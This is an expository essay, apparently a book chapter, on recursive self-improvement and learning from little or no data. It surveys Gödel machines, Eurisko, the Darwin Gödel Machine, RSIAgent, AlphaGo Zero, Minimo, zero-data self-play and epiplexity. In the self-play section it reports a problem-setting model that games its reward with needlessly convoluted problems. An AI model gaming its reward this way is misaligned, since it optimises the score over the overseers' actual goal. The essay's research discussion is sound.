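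The search is very slow at first. The longer a proof-writing program is, the smaller its share of the time. With 50 possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10³⁴ of the time. The machine might eventually prove that a faster search method is worth having, but it must use the slow method to find that proof.

Before any of this can begin, the machine needs six groups of axioms:

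- how each instruction changes the contents of the computer's memory;
- what each instruction and each physical action costs, and which inputs count as reward or punishment;
- how the environment can respond to the machine's actions;
- arithmetic, probability, statistics and the handling of strings of symbols;
- the machine's own starting software;
- the utility function, which states the goal.

The axioms about the environment can be very weak. One of Schmidhuber's options, much like Solomonoff's predictor, assumes only that the world follows some computable probability distribution. The machine can then learn contingent facts by observation, because one of its instructions adds the current contents of memory, including recent inputs, to the proof. The hardware axioms, however, have to be exact. A Gödel machine can therefore start with almost no information about the outside world, but it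 must start with a complete description of its own computer and software. It can hold this description without an infinite regress, just as a program can print its own text.

A system with weak axioms can prove less, though. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 in the evening, when the shops close at 8:30. The agent can prove that it should leave now and plan the details of the route later. That proof depends on the closing time and on the assumption that the shops will keep to it tonight. In another example, a machine with a 100-year lifetime proves that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware. The proof would need premises about materials, energy and the behavior of people, and nobody has written those down as axioms. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007), a later summary of the design, describes the original software as including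 "whatever is known about" the environment.

The machine will also miss some useful changes. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and the machine has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. With limited time and memory, it must also ignore improvements whose proofs are too long. Schmidhuber replies that people can't do much about an unprovable improvement either, but engineers often adopt unproven changes after trying them out.

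### Why AM and Eurisko ran out of steam

Douglas Lenat's discovery programs AM and Eurisko, which Hall cited, worked by trial and by rules of thumb. Lenat's *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977) says that AM started with about 100 concepts from elementary set theory, such as the union of two sets, and 250 heuristics, which are rules for deciding what to look at next and what is interesting. Within an hour, AM had rediscovered hundreds of familiar concepts, including the natural numbers and arithmetic. It also found the theorem that every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way.

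Then AM largely stopped making discoveries. Lenat's first explanation was that it had moved into new fields without suitable heuristics and could not invent any. To fix this, he built Eurisko to treat heuristics as one more field to explore, which proved much harder than he had expected.

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, first presented in 1983, Lenat and Brown reconsidered why AM had done well. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language LISP and made new concepts by altering the code. LISP is closely related to mathematics, so the altered code often defined another sensible mathematical concept. For example, using the same number for both inputs of multiplication gives squaring. Heuristics have no such relationship with LISP. Lenat wrote in *EURISKO* (1983) that the same kinds of alteration almost always made a good heuristic useless, and often harmful.

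AM therefore started with more knowledge than anyone had counted. Besides its concepts and heuristics, it had a language in which small changes to an expression tended to produce another meaningful expression. Lenat got further with Eurisko only after he developed a similar language for heuristics, which split each rule into dozens of labeled parts.

Eurisko then produced results in eight areas, including the design of fleets for the war game Traveller. Lenat gave it descriptions of 146 concepts from the game, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko the computer with a mind of its own*, and its fleet won a national tournament in 1981. In one run, Eurisko set up a separate task list for Traveller. The list shrank as the program ran out of things to try, and days later Eurisko merged it back into its general list for games. Eurisko had generated a limited number of questions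 from its knowledge of Traveller that its heuristics rated as worth asking.

Lenat also stored Eurisko's control code in a form the program could alter, so that it could improve the way it worked. He reported that the attempts had "always resulted in bugs" because Eurisko did not know enough about programming or about how learning works. It lacked most of the knowledge covered in the first three rows of the table.

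This diagnosis comes from the programs' designer and has had little independent testing. In *Discovery Systems*, Haase (1987) noted that AM had not led to a generation of automated mathematicians, despite its promise. But he gave Lenat credit for returning to the problem, since AI researchers usually abandoned a project after a few good examples. The computer scientist Tom Dietterich called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. One such study could have run AM with the same heuristics but a less mathematical language, which would have tested Lenat and Brown's explanation directly.

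### Testing in place of proof

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, dropped Schmidhuber's requirement of proof, which they considered impossible to meet for most changes, and tested each change instead. Their system began with a single coding agent, made up of a pretrained language model and a small program that let the model run commands and edit files. It then repeated these steps:

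1. Pick a parent from an archive of agents, favoring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. Have a language model read the record of a task that the parent failed and suggest an improvement to the parent's code.
3. Have the parent edit its own code to make that improvement.
4. Test the resulting agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

An agent can enter the archive even if it scores lower than its parent, because a later change may build on it. Some of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

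Over 80 rounds and about two weeks, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had added ways to view part of a long file, to edit it by replacing specific text, and to write several solutions and choose among them.

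The weights of the language model never changed. For SWE-bench, the model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had already learned from a vast amount of human writing and code. It could program in Python and find and fix bugs, and its training had covered the kinds of tools that programmers use. Eurisko lacked this mastery of programming, which explains why the kinds of edits that always broke Eurisko's control code often worked here. The system learned from its experiments which changes to its tools raised its score, but nearly everything else it needed had come from people.

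### Learning about new software

A system can also improve by learning about its surroundings while its weights stay fixed. *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides this work among three agents that run on pretrained language models. A curriculum agent sets practice tasks, an actor attempts them by writing programs, and a verifier checks the results without seeing the actor's reasoning. After the verdict, the actor revises a set of memory files that starts out empty. The system begins with a broad stage of about eight practice projects, up to four at a time. In the deeper stage that follows, each task depends on what went wrong or remained uncertain in the last one. The researchers then freeze the memory and test the system with it.

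Much of what goes into the memory is very specific and could easily have been otherwise. On a practice page for booking train seats, a column of the seat table was about 72 pixels wide if it contained a free seat and about 36 if it did not, so the columns moved whenever seats became free. An actor that assumed fixed positions misread two of the five displays. It then located the columns afresh each time and recorded the reason. The actor could not have derived this quirk, and general training text was unlikely to mention it.

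Zhu and colleagues measured the gains on two sets of tasks:

| Test | Average score with partial credit | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 (82 tasks in desktop software) | 71.97% → 78.98% | 31 → 35 |
| Agents' Last Exam (67 tasks from professional work) | 83.75% → 84.82% | 33 → 34 |

The final scores reflect exploration on only 41 of the 82 OSWorld tasks and 19 of the 67 others. The remaining tasks kept their original scores. The curriculum agent could also see the test task, and the deeper stage included practice on it. The results therefore show that the system can prepare for a known task in unfamiliar software. They are weaker evidence that it learns the software well enough to handle tasks it has not prepared for.

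The system earned more partial credit than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 72.60% on OSWorld and 82.26% on Agents' Last Exam. But the published scores came from different setups, and on Agents' Last Exam the system was ahead before it explored anything. Astra still completed slightly more of those tasks in full.

Practice sometimes hurt performance. In some form-filling runs, the actor recorded a rule that treated markers for missing data as valid answers, and later attempts followed that rule instead of looking for the missing facts. The researchers also compared the stages on four tasks, chosen because they had shown gains. When the system started with an empty memory and went through only the deeper stage, two tasks had lower scores than with no practice. With the broad stage first, all four improved. The sample is small and favorable, but the results suggest that narrow practice works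 better when the system already has some general knowledge of the software.

As with the Darwin Gödel Machine, the models had most of the necessary knowledge before the run began. GLM-5.3, the default actor, could already write programs and understand error messages. Kimi-K3, which served as curriculum agent and verifier, could interpret screenshots. A learner with no built-in knowledge would have had to learn these skills before it could learn anything from its first practice project.

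### Getting better at improving

A system can score higher on a fixed test without getting better at improving itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench in 80 rounds, but an improver that never got better could produce the same rise by making enough attempts and keeping the ones that worked.

To measure how well a system can improve programs, researchers have to compare different versions of the system. They can give an early version and a later version the same starting program and budget, then see which produces the better result. Recursive self-improvement requires later versions to keep producing better results than earlier ones in this test.

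Zhang, Hu and colleagues argued that an agent that gets better at programming should also get better at improving itself, because editing an agent's code is a programming task. They tested this with a variant in which the original agent made all the edits, and it did less well than the full system. This supports their argument for programming, though the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive stayed fixed. A later system, *Hyperagents* (2026), lets the agent that proposes changes rewrite itself too. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, from a group that includes Schmidhuber, judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, because the researchers found that an agent's own score did not predict this well.

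RSIAgent offers a smaller piece of evidence. In a test on 40 computer games, the system had up to 15 rounds to play each game, find the game's faults and revise it. Zhu and colleagues compared the system with and without memory from earlier practice, starting both versions from the same games. Memory raised the average score by 3.4 to 4.0 points in each of the four sets of games. The system had therefore become better at improving games, as judged by another language model, but the experiment did not test whether it had become better at improving itself.

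What a system already knows can determine whether its attempts to improve itself make it better or worse. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer*, wrote a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of any program it receives and keeps the best one. They then ran this program on itself for several rounds and measured how well each version improved other programs. From the same starting program, the versions got better with GPT-4 as the language model and worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. The two models differ in more than knowledge, so the comparison can't isolate what caused the opposite results.

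*AI self-improvement is possible* nevertheless argues that a system could start well below human ability and work its way up by improving itself. Human children learn basic actions more slowly than other animals do but end up far more capable. The post takes this as a sign that the brain spends childhood building better learning systems out of simpler ones. Because signals travel about a million times as fast in wires as in nerve cells, it estimates that a machine with enough parallel hardware could go through the same process in between five minutes and a day. Eighteen years divided by a million is about nine and a half minutes, which is within that range.

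A reader of the post replied that human infancy is long because a baby with a more developed brain would not fit through the birth canal. If that is right, the argument loses its main evidence. The estimate also scales up only the speed of thinking. A child spends much of those eighteen years watching objects fall, trying things out and talking with adults, and a faster brain would not make any of that happen a million times faster.

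## Learning by derivation

A faster computer speeds up derivation, because a system that computes new conclusions from information it already has doesn't have to wait for the outside world. Learning from physical events, such as a stone falling, still takes as long as the events themselves. If derivation could supply most of what a system needs to know, a system that starts with no knowledge might become an expert as quickly as its hardware allowed.

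Derivation can teach something new, despite the old objection that the premises already contain the conclusions. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. The rules fit on a page, yet they determine who would win if both sides played perfectly. A machine with unlimited time could find out by following every possible game to its end. But Go has about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, so no real machine can do this, and someone who has just read the rules has no idea where to put the first stone. After years of practice, the same person can see at a glance that a group of stones is lost. Practice has taught the player conclusions that already followed from the rules but would have taken far too long to work out during a game.

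### Epiplexity

The usual measures of information don't capture this gain. A fixed procedure hardly raises the Kolmogorov complexity of the data it transforms, because the shortest program for the original data, followed by the procedure, produces the result. In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out that AlphaZero seems to have learned almost nothing by this standard. The rules of its games and its learning algorithm are short, so its trained network also has a short description, even though it is large and plays better than any person.

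Their alternative, epiplexity (from "epistemic complexity"), measures how much structure a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. Imagine sending someone a data set in two parts: a program that predicts the data, and then a correction for everything the program failed to predict. For data X and a time limit T, let P\* be the program that makes the whole message shortest on average:

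P\* = the program P, running within time T, that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, P(X) is the probability it gives the data, and E is the average over the data that might turn up. The epiplexity of X is |P\*|, the length of the best program. The other term is the time-bounded entropy, the bits that even this program can't predict.

A million flips of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time have high entropy, about 469,000 bits, but very low epiplexity, because a short program can encode the bias and there is nothing more to learn. English text has much more epiplexity, since a program that predicts it well must contain spelling, grammar and a lot about the world.

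Computation can create information for an observer only if the observer's computing time is limited. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string of bits. An observer with unlimited time can try every seed, so for that observer the string contains only as much randomness as the seed. Finzi and colleagues prove that for any observer whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the string's length, nearly every bit is unpredictable and the string has almost no structure to learn.

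Computation can also create learnable structure. In Conway's Game of Life, each cell on a grid lives or dies at every step according to how many of its neighbors are alive. From a random start, small patterns called gliders often appear and move across the grid. An observer with unlimited computing power can predict the grid by applying the rule to every cell, so it doesn't need the concept of a glider. A limited observer predicts better by learning which kinds of objects exist and how they behave. To hold that knowledge, it may need a longer program than the one that generated the data.

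To estimate epiplexity, Finzi and colleagues train a network on the data and add up the amount by which its prediction error exceeds the final error. If the error averages 3 bits per character over a million characters and ends at 2, the estimate is a million bits. They also describe a more rigorous method that compares a network with a second network trained on the first one's output.

The theory is less complete than the measurements. The proof that high-epiplexity data exist assumes that certain functions are easy to compute and hard to reverse. It guarantees only that epiplexity grows with the logarithm of the data's length, which is far less structure than networks seem to extract from real data. Epiplexity also counts all structure equally, whether or not it helps with a given task.

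### AlphaGo Zero

The clearest case of learning by derivation comes from the game of Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. Experts had thought such a win was at least another ten years away, according to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020). AlphaGo had begun by studying human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind described in 2017, used none.

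AlphaGo Zero had a single neural network. Given a board position, the network produced a probability *p* for each move and an estimate *v* of who would win, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. It started with random weights and improved in a loop:

1. **Search.** Before each move, the program looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, running 1,600 simulations that followed the moves the network considered promising. The share of simulations that went to each move gave a new set of probabilities, π, which was usually better than *p*.
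2. **Self-play.** The program chose moves for both sides according to π until the game ended. The rules then gave the result *z*, which was +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser.
3. **Network update.** Gradient descent adjusted the weights to make (z − v)² − Σ π log p smaller, with a small penalty for large weights. This moved *v* toward the actual result and *p* toward the probabilities that the search had found.

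In each round, the network learned to immediately suggest moves that had previously taken 1,600 simulations to find. The next search started from these better suggestions, so it found even better moves.

AlphaGo Zero played at random at first. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee, and after three days and 4.9 million games it beat that version by 100 games to 0. A larger network trained for 40 days on 29 million games and beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier version, by 89 games to 11. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and it came to prefer some of its own. It mastered ladders only late in its training, although human beginners learn these chains of forced captures early.

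The three days are a slightly misleading measure of speed. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 200 moves a game, 4.9 million games would take around twelve years on a single machine playing them one after another. DeepMind shortened this by playing many games at once. Later in 2017, AlphaGo Zero's successor, AlphaZero, overtook the leading chess program after four hours of training, but it used 5,000 specialized processors to generate the games.

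Go suited this method unusually well, and few other subjects have all of its advantages. DeepMind knew the rules exactly, so its program could simulate any move without error and as fast as the hardware allowed. Every game ended with a clear winner, and a bad move wasted only computing time. Because the program played against itself, it also had an opponent of the right strength at every stage.

### Mathematics from axioms

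Formal mathematics is like Go in that a few axioms and rules of inference define what counts as a proof, and a computer can check every step. But the rules of mathematics don't set a goal, as the rules of Go do, so a mathematician has to decide which statements are worth proving.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, an agent that chooses its own problems. Its network is a transformer, the kind used in language models, and starts with random weights. The researchers gave Minimo the axioms of one subject at a time: propositional logic, the arithmetic of whole numbers, or group theory (the algebra of symmetry).

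It first writes conjectures, one symbol at a time. An untrained network would normally produce gibberish, so a filter allows only symbols that can continue a well-formed statement. Even with random weights, more than 90% of attempts end in a complete statement within the 150-symbol limit.

The agent then looks for proofs with the same kind of tree search as AlphaGo Zero, using its network to decide which steps to try. Without such guidance, proof search proves very little because there are too many sequences of steps to try. If ten steps are possible at every point, there are 10²⁰ sequences of 20 steps. *Peano* (2022), which introduced the proof language that Minimo uses, found that an unguided search solved only the most trivial exercises from an online algebra course.

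When Minimo proves a conjecture, it learns from the steps and records how difficult the conjecture was. It uses these records to learn to write conjectures that it finds hard but can still prove, and these become harder as it improves. It can also learn from failed searches, because steps that fail to prove one statement may prove another. Relabeling failed searches as proofs of the statements they did derive gave Minimo hundreds of additional theorems.

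In all three subjects, the agent got better at proving its own conjectures. It also got better at proving theorems it had never seen, taken from a logic textbook and a set of arithmetic exercises. Lenat's AM started with hand-written concepts and heuristics, and it proposed conjectures without trying to prove them. Minimo shows that an agent can do elementary mathematics starting with only the axioms and a good learning rule. It is less clear whether Minimo would rediscover mathematics that people care about, because it looks for statements that are difficult for it to prove, and such statements can be pointless.

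### A learner that generates its own data

AlphaGo Zero and Minimo each learned one subject whose rules people had written down. An AI that starts with no built-in knowledge needs to learn more general structure, the kind that many types of data share.

One way for an AI with no built-in knowledge to start learning is to train on the output of random programs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (Bloem, 2025) explains why this can work by comparing two monkeys. A monkey at a typewriter will eventually produce the works of Shakespeare, but it has to hit every letter correctly. A monkey at a computer will probably produce them sooner, because it only has to type a program that prints them, and such a program can be shorter than the works. Random programs therefore produce patterned text far more often than random typing does. Bloem passed random characters through randomly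 chosen neural networks and trained a transformer on the output. The transformer then did better than chance at predicting six simple data sets it had never seen, and larger versions predicted them more accurately. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorem, because Bloem assumes that some computation, possibly with random input, produced the data.

However, most random programs are useless for training, and the useful ones change as the learner improves. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) adapt the choice of programs to the learner. They train two transformers of the same design, both starting from random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs, and the other, the learner, tries to predict their output one byte at a time. The programs run on a universal Turing machine, a very simple version of the universal computer in Solomonoff's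 method. Its language has eight basic instructions for moving along a tape of memory cells, changing a cell, looping, reading and printing, plus ten shortcuts for common combinations. Any string of instructions will run, so the generator doesn't have to learn to avoid errors.

Each round has four steps:

1. The generator writes new programs. The system adds slightly altered copies of programs that scored well before, and some programs from earlier rounds.
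2. The machine runs them all, supplying random bytes whenever a program asks for input, and saves the output.
3. The learner takes one training step toward predicting the output.
4. The system gives every program a score and trains the generator to write more programs like the high scorers.

The scoring rule in step 4 was the hardest part to design. A score for being difficult to predict would be easy to exploit, because a program can always make its output harder by mixing in random bytes. Cowsik and colleagues instead score a program by whether it would teach the learner more of what it has lately been learning. In round *e*, the score of program *i* is

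rᵢ = | gᵢ · P(θ_{e/2} − θ_e) |.

θ_e is the list of the learner's current weights, and θ_{e/2} is the list from halfway through its training so far. The difference between them shows which way the weights have moved. The gradient gᵢ measures how the learner's error on the program's output would change if each weight changed slightly. P rescales the differences the way the training algorithm does, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products.

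If the learner has already mastered the output, gᵢ is close to zero and so is the score. Random bytes produce a large gradient, but its direction is unrelated to the learner's progress, so the products mostly cancel. A program scores well if the learner can still improve on it and the improvement continues in the direction of recent learning. The researchers chose this rule after testing several at small scale. When they reversed the sign of the score, the learner ended up worse than an untrained network.

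### What the learner could predict

The researchers then tested the learner on natural data that they had not used to update its weights. Each result in the table averages the predictions of four networks with one million weights each. Results are in bits needed to encode each byte, so lower is better. A predictor that gives every byte value equal probability needs 8.

| Data | Self-play | Fixed random programs |
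|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Computer code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Small color photographs | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Recorded speech (8-bit) | 2.27 | 3.93 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |
| Random bytes | 8.02 | 8.02 |

Both columns use the same programming language, but the programs in the right-hand column are made of randomly chosen instructions, with no generator to select them. On DNA, which the researchers encoded with eight symbols, these random programs capture little more than the alphabet, because eight equally likely symbols take 3 bits each. Access to every possible program therefore helps little unless something directs the search.

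By round 512, the generator had written about half a million new programs, including some that print Fibonacci numbers, geometric sequences, and quadratic and cubic sequences. The researchers found none of these sequences in the output of 164 million random programs. They also trained new learners on programs from different stages of the run, and those trained on later programs predicted text, audio and images better. The later programs also had higher epiplexity.

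Results were more mixed when self-play was compared with hand-designed data. These data were strings generated by random grammars, with parts nested like the clauses of a sentence. Networks trained on the strings did better on text and code than networks trained by self-play, but much worse on images, music and speech. A human designer who knows roughly what the learner will face can still help it more than self-play does, at least at this scale.

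The learner also picked up new tasks from examples, with no change to its weights. It scored close to 100% on reversing a string, looking up entries in a list it had just read, and tracking a stack, where the last item added is the first removed. It also learned to find the largest or smallest of several numbers and to add two numbers, starting again from 0 after 255. In the addition task, it began by guessing common bytes, then tried copying earlier ones, and became much less confident when that failed. After about four examples it added the last four binary digits correctly, and after eight it got the first four right as well. Networks trained on random grammars did well only on the lookup task, and those trained on fixed random programs learned little from the examples.

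Self-play also helped a network learn faster from real data. A network that began with self-play needed 320 million tokens (here, bytes) of everyday sounds to finish learning from them, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The gap in accuracy had narrowed considerably by the end. These token counts also exclude the self-play itself, which could take up to 34 billion tokens.

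The experiments were small. The largest network had under 25 million weights, less than a fifth as many as the smallest GPT-2, and could look at only 4,096 tokens at a time. At 5.34 bits per byte, the small learner predicts web text less well than a plain table of how often each character occurs in English, though larger networks did better. The process also used some natural data, because Cowsik and colleagues chose settings such as the learning rate by checking which ones gave the best predictions of web text and DNA. This lets in only a little information, but a system on its own would not have had this test.

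### Universal structure and contingent facts

To explain why a learner that had never seen natural data kept getting better at predicting it, Cowsik and colleagues adapt a formula that researchers use for ordinary language models. The original says that prediction error falls as a model gets more weights and more data. They split the data into two kinds:

L = E + A / N^α + B / D_c^β + C / D_u^γ.

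L is the prediction error, and E is the part of that error no learner could remove. N is the number of weights, D_c is the amount of contingent information the model has learned from, and D_u is the amount of universal structure it has learned from. The remaining letters are constants for a given kind of data. Natural text increases both D_c and D_u. Self-play increases only D_u, so the third term never shrinks, and the error settles at a higher level than it would with real data.

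Until then, the formula predicts steady improvement, which matches the experiments. On web text, ten times as much computing for self-play removed about a quarter of the error above the estimated final level, a somewhat faster rate than earlier studies found for models trained on real text. For computer code and formal mathematics, self-play was slower than training on real data. Because the rates are broadly similar, Cowsik and colleagues cautiously suggest that universal structure may account for an important part of what language models learn from human text.

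That may well be right, but similar rates are weak evidence for it, because two learners can approach their final levels equally fast even if one ends up far worse than the other. Nobody has measured D_c and D_u separately either, so the formula describes the results but has not been independently tested.

The researchers are more certain that self-play can't supply facts about a particular world, which "must ultimately enter through interaction with that world". A learner trained this way may know that a word that has appeared once is likely to appear again, but it can't know that Paris is the capital of France. It can pick up some of these facts from what it is reading, such as which letters are common in a passage. In principle, a learner with an unlimited context could learn a whole subject by reading, but then it would no longer be learning from computation alone.

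### "Zero data" with a pretrained model

Several systems from 2025 are also described as learning from zero data, but in a much weaker sense. Absolute Zero, R-Zero and Agent0 all begin with a language model already trained on an enormous amount of human writing. "Zero" means that people supplied no further problems or answers.

In Absolute Zero, one model both sets problems and solves them. R-Zero uses two copies of a model, one for each role. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also uses two copies and gives them a tool for running code. The copy that sets problems is rewarded most when the solver's answers split evenly between the most common answer and all others, which suggests the problem is at the edge of the solver's ability. It gets an extra reward for problems that lead the solver to use the tool. The solver then trains on problems where between 30% and 80% of its answers agree.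 Nobody provides the correct answers, so the system treats the most common one as correct and can train the solver on a mistake.

Xia and colleagues compared the systems on seven sets of mathematics problems, using two sizes of the Qwen3 model from Alibaba. The table gives average scores in percent.

| System | Smaller model (4 billion weights) | Larger model (8 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.6 | 49.2 |
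| Original model with code tool | 44.2 | 53.2 |
| Absolute Zero (with code tool) | 46.4 | 52.6 |
| R-Zero | 49.1 | 54.7 |
| Agent0 (with code tool) | 52.5 | 58.2 |

Agent0 reports an 18% gain in mathematics, which is a rise of nine points, from 49.2 to 58.2. Four of those points came from giving the larger model the code tool, before any self-play. Absolute Zero scored slightly below the larger model with the same tool. One group measured both its own system and its competitors, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

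Self-play improves the models, but the gains are small compared with what the models already knew. All the tests use problems written in human language, which a network with random weights could not read. The results show that a system that knows a lot can improve by practicing, but they are only weak evidence about whether a system that starts with no knowledge could do the same.

### Where self-play stalls

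Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that systems that set their own problems level off in practice, although in principle they could keep improving forever. They traced this to two causes. They used proofs in the formal language Lean, where a program checks every answer, so wrong answers could not have caused the plateau. Their system started with a pretrained prover of 7 billion weights and 3,323 problems to solve. One copy of the model, the conjecturer, wrote easier problems related to the unsolved ones, and the solver practiced on them.

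The usual reward for a conjecturer depends only on how often the solver succeeds, and is highest for problems that are difficult but solvable. Over a long run, the conjecturer learned to earn this reward with needlessly complicated problems. More than 80% of its statements ended in a string of alternatives joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the original problems, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver had more solvable problems to practice on, but they helped it less with the problems that mattered.

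Bailey and colleagues added a third copy of the model, a guide that scores each new problem for relevance and clarity. This kept the problems simple, and the estimated share of target problems that the system would solve in the long run rose from 65.5% to 67.1%, a gain only slightly larger than the uncertainty in the estimate. Showing the conjecturer which problems were still unsolved made a bigger difference. With neither that information nor the guide, self-play did no better than ordinary practice on the target problems alone. Freezing the conjecturer to stop it from going astray didn't work well either, because the solver soon mastered all the problems it could pose.

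The solver can also cause a stall. When trained with one common method, it quickly settled on a single approach to each problem, so it solved any given problem either nearly every time or almost never. The conjecturer gets no reward for either kind of problem, so it got no signal about which problems were useful and stopped learning.

With both faults under control, the system solved more problems in 200 rounds than a model almost a hundred times its size solved with four attempts at each. It also solved nearly a tenth of the problems that ordinary practice never solved. But its progress leveled off with about a third of the problems unsolved. Some of these may be impossible to solve because they were mistranslated into Lean, although the researchers used another language model to screen for such errors.

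The guide was also a source of human knowledge. The researchers wrote its instructions after a long trial run in which they read the conjecturer's problems and looked for flaws. The guide learned nothing during the run, and Bailey and colleagues expect it would have to learn for the system to solve the hardest problems.

*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general reason for stalling. When one model both sets and solves the problems, it has the same knowledge in both roles, so it cannot set problems that go beyond that knowledge. The researchers therefore give the problem-setter documents from a large collection of human text. They found this critical to their results, which included an average gain, across eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning, of 5.3 points over the best training on fixed problems.

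This explanation doesn't fit AlphaGo Zero, whose two sides also shared a single network. In Go, though, the network kept getting new information from the rules, because the end of every game showed whether its judgment had been right. Everything there is to know about good play follows from the rules of Go, but no amount of practice with a set of axioms can reveal facts that don't follow from those axioms.

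### Could pure thought produce physics?

The Game of Life offers a small test of the most ambitious claim for derivation, that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the laws of physics by thinking alone. A rule of the same type determines whether a cell will be alive at the next step from whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbors are alive. There are 18 combinations of these conditions, each with two possible outcomes, which makes 262,144 possible rules. Without making any observations, a system could study every rule and learn a great deal about patterns such as gliders, but it could not tell which rule a computer in the next room was running.

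Reasoning can also narrow the possibilities in real physics. In 1910, the physicist Vladimir Ignatowski assumed that the laws of motion are the same for all steadily moving observers and that no place, time or direction is special. He showed that these assumptions leave little undecided except one number, a maximum speed. An infinite maximum gives Newton's account of space and time, and a finite one gives Einstein's. The mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918 that, for a broad class of laws, energy is conserved if the laws don't change over time. In three-dimensional space, an influence that spreads evenly and loses nothing on the way must weaken with the square of the distance, as gravity does in Newton's theory.

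A system that prefers simple explanations might well arrive at all of these. Cowsik's generator discovered some sequences that physicists use. For example, the distances that a dropped stone has fallen after one second, two seconds and so on form a quadratic sequence. But all the derived results depend on assumptions that logic does not require, such as three dimensions or laws that stay the same. The Game of Life is logically consistent, even though it has preferred directions and patterns that vanish without a trace. Derivation can therefore give a system a short list of plausible laws, and the system may then need only a few observations to choose among them.

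Constants are harder to derive. Ignatowski argued that there may be a maximum speed, but only by measurement do we know that it is about 300,000 kilometers per second. The Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, contains at least 19 numbers that physicists have to measure. Even at three digits each, 19 numbers have 10⁵⁷ possible combinations. The astronomer Arthur Eddington tried to derive one such number, which sets the strength of electromagnetism, from pure theory. He first argued that its inverse had to be exactly 136. When better measurements came out nearer to 137, he found an argument for 137, but the measured value is about 137.036.

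A deeper and simpler law might fix all of these numbers. A system that searched through simple laws might then come across the right one, but could recognize it only by comparing the law's predictions with the world. The computation could also be far too large to carry out, as it already is for perfect play in Go, which has much simpler rules.

Even with the correct law and all its constants, an AI could not derive facts that depend on history. The number of planets, for example, depends on how a particular cloud of gas and dust happened to collapse. In 1596, Johannes Kepler argued that there were exactly six planets because the five regular solids fit between their orbits, but there are eight. The facts an AI would need to improve its own hardware also depend on history. With the right equations and constants, it could calculate how a transistor of a given size and material would behave,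 but not which transistors are in the computer it runs on, what flaws they have, or who could manufacture better ones.

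## Learning by experiment

A program can find out how much memory its computer has by requesting more and more until a request fails. Experiments like this supply contingent facts that a program can't derive. How quickly a system can learn about the world depends on how many experiments it needs and how long each one takes.

### Choosing an experiment

An ideal experimenter repeats four steps:

1. Hold a set of hypotheses, each with a probability.
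2. Choose an action whose result should help to tell them apart.
3. Carry out the action and observe the result.
4. Multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that it gave to this result, then rescale so that they all add up to 1.

AIXI follows a similar loop, but it chooses the action that promises the most reward. An experimenter who wants knowledge can choose the action *a* with the largest expected information gain:

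gain(*a*) = H − Σ P(*o* | *a*) × H(*o*, *a*).

H is the entropy of the current probabilities, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, which measures the experimenter's uncertainty in bits. P(*o* | *a*) is the chance of observing result *o* after action *a*, and H(*o*, *a*) is the entropy that would remain after that result. The gain is therefore the current uncertainty minus the average uncertainty expected after the action.

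Suppose a learner starts with 2²⁰ (about a million) equally likely hypotheses, which is an entropy of 20 bits. An error-free yes/no test gains exactly one bit if half of the hypotheses predict a "yes", and no yes/no test can gain more on average. Twenty tests that each halve the remaining hypotheses leave only one. A badly chosen test, such as one that can only confirm or rule out a single hypothesis, gains about 0.00002 bits on average. A learner that checked hypotheses one at a time would need about half a million tests on average.

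Unreliable answers raise the number. If each answer is wrong 10% of the time, a test can gain at most

1 − (0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ (10/9)) ≈ 0.53 bits.

The average number of tests needed is at least 20 divided by 0.53, or about 38, and only a carefully designed series of questions comes close. The obvious precaution is to repeat each of the 20 questions eleven times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, this finds the right hypothesis more than 99% of the time, but it takes 220 tests.

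A learner can gain nothing from an experiment even when its result is unpredictable. If every hypothesis gives heads a probability of one half, flipping a coin does not help the learner choose between the hypotheses.

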